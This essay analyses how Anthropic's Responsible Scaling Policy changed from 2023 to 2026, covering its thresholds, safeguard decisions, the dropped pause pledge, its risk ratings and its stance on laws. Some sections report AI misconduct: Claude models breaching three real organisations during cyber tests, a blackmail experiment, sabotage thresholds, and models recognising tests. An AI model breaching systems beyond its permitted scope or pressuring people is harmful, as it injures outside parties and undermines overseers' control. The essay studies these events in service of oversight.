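The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It named two sources of catastrophe: people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, and AI systems that spread by themselves and act against their designers' intentions. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. A footnote excluded slower social processes, which ruled out job losses and most ways of seizing power. The absence of these risks from the policy is therefore weak evidence of how much anyone worried about them.

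The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely copied from the US rules for handling dangerous germs:

- Level 1 models, such as a chess program, pose no risk of catastrophe.
- Level 2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be useful to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, here.
- Level 3 models substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. The test for the second was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.
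- Level 4 and above had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write one for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model.

Each level required safeguards on how people could use a model and on how securely the company stored it, since a thief could misuse even an unreleased model. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement of Anthropic's policies written for the British government, called this provision perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

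Anthropic also said it would assess a model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, so it could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Amodei said in November 2023 that he had spent 10–20% of his time for three months on the policy, and that one cofounder had spent half of theirs. But following such a policy is much harder than writing it, and in 2023 Anthropic had not yet developed a model that would test its commitment.

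### Which risks got a threshold

| Risk | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Main example of misuse | Threshold | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons |
| Cyberattacks | An example of misuse, for later study | Under assessment | No threshold |
| Loss of control | Threshold for self-copying | Checkpoint that prompts more tests | Threshold for sabotage by a trusted AI system |
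| Automated AI research | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| Power seizure | Outside scope, except through misuse | None | None of its own |
| Economic disruption | Outside scope | None | None |

Automated research is the clearest case of a concern appearing in Anthropic's policy before its speeches. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) added a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. It took effect in October 2024, the same month that Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which did not convey this concern. Clark and Kaplan began to stress the subject in public a year later.

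The pattern is reversed for cyberattacks. In 2024 Anthropic promised to assess the danger and said that the model skills useful to attackers might also help defenders. Its policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026, a month after Amodei had put cybersecurity first among the dangers that a law should require tests for. Yet the company took its most expensive known precaution, keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, because of the risk of cyberattacks. The policy therefore omits at least one risk that Anthropic will give up money to reduce.

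Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not directly address power seizure, although Amodei ranked that risk above biological weapons in January 2026. The closest it comes is an industry-wide recommendation that, once AI can automate research, companies have controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing it. This fits Amodei's worry about the power of AI companies, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation unilaterally.

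### The dangers that triggered safeguards

Biological and chemical weapons are the only danger that has led Anthropic to raise the safety level of its models. The company activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. These included filters on dangerous answers, which increase what Anthropic pays to run some models each time a customer uses them.

Anthropic treated the model as if it had reached the threshold for the safeguards, as its policy required in case of doubt, without establishing that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but could not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials ended.

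Anthropic had also made the policy easier to meet shortly beforehand. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's successor in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that would-be attackers were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. Both reasons are plausible, but the timing is awkward because each change removed a requirement that was about to apply.

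Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The second threshold, CB-2, changed in May 2026. In February it applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts cause far more damage than Covid-19. The revised version applies to a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists throughout the making of a weapon. Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it had found that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding sounds close to the February wording. However, the revision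 also lowered the threshold in one respect, since a weapon now needs only to match Covid-19 in its consequences. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold.

### A line that was hard to draw

Anthropic has had even more trouble applying its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

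The company rewrote the threshold in February, April and July. The February version applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example of doubled progress. In a normal year, developers might use 3 times as much computing power and their methods might become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

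The July revision also says that AI does not meet the threshold if it makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but progress slows for other reasons, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that nothing in this case would suggest that progress was about to accelerate sharply. This reading favours the company, but it is sensible for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It also means that AI could be doing most of the research without crossing the threshold. Cotra nevertheless thought by November that Anthropic had crossed even this version.

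Crossing the line now has milder consequences than it would have had in 2024. The older policy required at least level 3 security, and Anthropic expected to also need a strong case that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. Under version 3.0, Anthropic doesn't have to stop, but it must carry out a list of projects, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. It must also get an outside review of its risk report if it has removed important details from the public version.

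### Dropping the pledge

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The first list consists mainly of plans and public goals, which the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Under the second, stricter list, each developer should present a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

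Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of safety alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The underlying argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

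The third reason is the weakest. The pledge to pause was meant for the case in which Anthropic could build a model but not the safeguards for it. Anthropic cited the likelihood of that case as a reason to remove the pledge, although it was the situation in which the pledge would have required a pause. The company also said it had recognised from the beginning that it might be unable to build the later safeguards. If so, it made an unconditional promise in 2023 while suspecting that it might be unable to meet the promise's safeguard requirements.

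The argument about competition is better, but it contradicts the 2023 footnote. That footnote entirely ruled out justifying a decision to go ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic may now use those risks as part of its justification, but it must say openly when the absolute risk is high, compare itself with its competitors, and get explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

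Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined levels 4 and 5 so loosely that any model would pass. It said it had considered this but thought it would betray the policy's intent. Openly dropping a promise is more honest than weakening it through loose definitions, though the practical result may be similar.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, credits the policy and its imitators with serving as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" is that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies within months of the first version. The same influence could weaken other companies' policies if they also copy Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause.

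Anthropic kept two conditions under which it would delay a highly capable model, so the title of a report on the change by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, goes a little too far: *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The first condition is that Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. The second is that all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic would wait until it matched them. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when a promise would matter most. The first may never apply, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

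In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July it had stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two conditions didn't cover.

### From "very low" to "low"

The February policy also required regular reports on the risks of all the company's public models. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), discusses sabotage by AI before any other threat. It places loss of control ahead of biological weapons, as Amodei's January essay did, while the policy's own table lists them in the reverse order.

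Through the first half of 2026, Anthropic rated the danger from misaligned models as "very low". Its May assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 said the risk was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The summary of the June report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the rating as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the "very low" rating for Fable 5 on 24 July and found no new cause for concern in Opus 5.

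On 1 September, in its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm, calling it "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. So the company had learned that its earlier confidence was too high, not that the new models had worse intentions than the old ones. This implies that the earlier models were probably riskier than Anthropic had reported.

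Two critics had already questioned that confidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argued that the card was more reassuring than its evidence justified. The post questioned whether the tests measured what they were meant to, and pointed out that models may recognise a test and that similar models did the judging. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argued that alignment methods were improving more slowly than capabilities, so the risk would keep rising until something went wrong. He thought the absence of a disaster was only modest evidence of safety. The September change partly supports both criticisms.

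The "low" risk rating is about the models Anthropic has now. It isn't directly comparable to the 25% chance of a very bad outcome that Amodei gave Axios in 2025, because he was talking about everything that AI might bring, from every developer, with no time limit.

### The incidents and the pauses

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, with incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a third that Anthropic used only internally, and that harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

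Anthropic said it had set up the tests incorrectly. That makes the incidents partly a human failure, because a model told to attack a practice target may not detect that the target is real. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer that can't reliably isolate its tests from the outside world will have the same difficulty with a model that actually tries to escape.

In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, some of which give it considerable freedom to act. The pause covered only part of the company's training, but the February policy did not require it. In the autumn Anthropic went further and postponed the start of its next model's training to January.

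The disclosures are stronger evidence of concern about loss of control than the January essay was. In the best-known experiment Amodei described in the essay, Claude blackmailed fictional employees, whereas the summer's incidents had real victims. Anthropic also reported them less than three months before it filed its prospectus. But publishing them may have been the safer choice, since OpenAI's larger incident had become public two weeks earlier and investigators might have found Anthropic's anyway.

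### Positions on particular laws

Anthropic's support for strict laws weakened and later recovered. It was strong in July 2023, when Amodei asked the Senate to require safety tests. A year later, California was considering SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them for taking too little care even before any harm occurred. In a letter to the state assembly that July, Anthropic declined to support the bill as it stood. It asked legislators to remove a planned state agency and to narrow the power to sue before harm occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew what good practice was.

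California legislators accepted many of Anthropic's requests for changes to SB 1047. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it the following month.

The letters can be used to defend Anthropic or to criticise it. The company was more favourable to the final bill than OpenAI, which opposed it, and this offended other technology companies. But Amodei had asked for stricter powers than the bill's in Washington, when no such law was close to passing there, and his company then worked to weaken the bill in California, where it was close to passing. He later explained that the shape of the risks was still unclear in 2023 and 2024, which fits the July letter well but his Senate testimony badly.

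In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. His position hurt Anthropic politically by putting it at odds with the Trump administration and much of the AI industry.

Anthropic then backed a series of disclosure laws. Amodei credits the company with helping to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. The laws placed little burden on Anthropic, but its support for them shows which risks it wanted legislation to cover. SB 53 covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that an AI carries out without real human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. It does not address jobs or governments using AI to entrench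 themselves.

Amodei presented his June 2026 proposal for mandatory tests as a response to Mythos, but Anthropic had already planned part of it. The company's safety goals, published in February, included proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning rules that grow stricter as the risk rises. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic more than any law it had helped to pass.

### February and September

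Anthropic can be accused of inconsistency. In February it gave up the one promise that could have forced it to slow down, because its competitors might not slow down too. Seven months later Amodei told those competitors that everyone had to slow down. His appeal would have been more convincing if Anthropic had still been bound by its own promise. Anthropic had also changed its definition of catastrophic harm. The botnet that Amodei feared in September, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would have counted as a catastrophe under the 2023 policy. It might not count under the February version, which refers "generally" to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

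The best defence is that both positions follow from the same argument. If pausing alone only gives the lead to careless developers, a company should refuse to promise a lone pause and should try to get everyone to slow down together. Version 3.0 already said that outside bodies should decide whether each developer's safety case was good enough, and that countries should coordinate their rules. Amodei's September plan, with its evaluators and common limits, is one way to do this. He has also never asked other companies to do something while exempting his own.

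The defence is right on the narrow point that a company can refuse to stop alone while asking everyone to slow down. Much of arms control relies on the same combination. The real reversal came between 2023 and February 2026, when Anthropic began to take its competitors' behaviour into account in deciding what was acceptable for it to do.

The defence fits Anthropic's later actions less well. In February it argued that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe, but it paused some training alone in the summer and delayed a new model alone in the autumn. A short pause by one company probably does less harm than the February argument implied, and these pauses were probably also too small to test that argument. Both points suggest that Anthropic could have kept some version of its pledge, perhaps with a time limit.

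Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Until then, Anthropic can abandon them more easily than it abandoned the pledge, because doing that required a new version of the policy and a public explanation.
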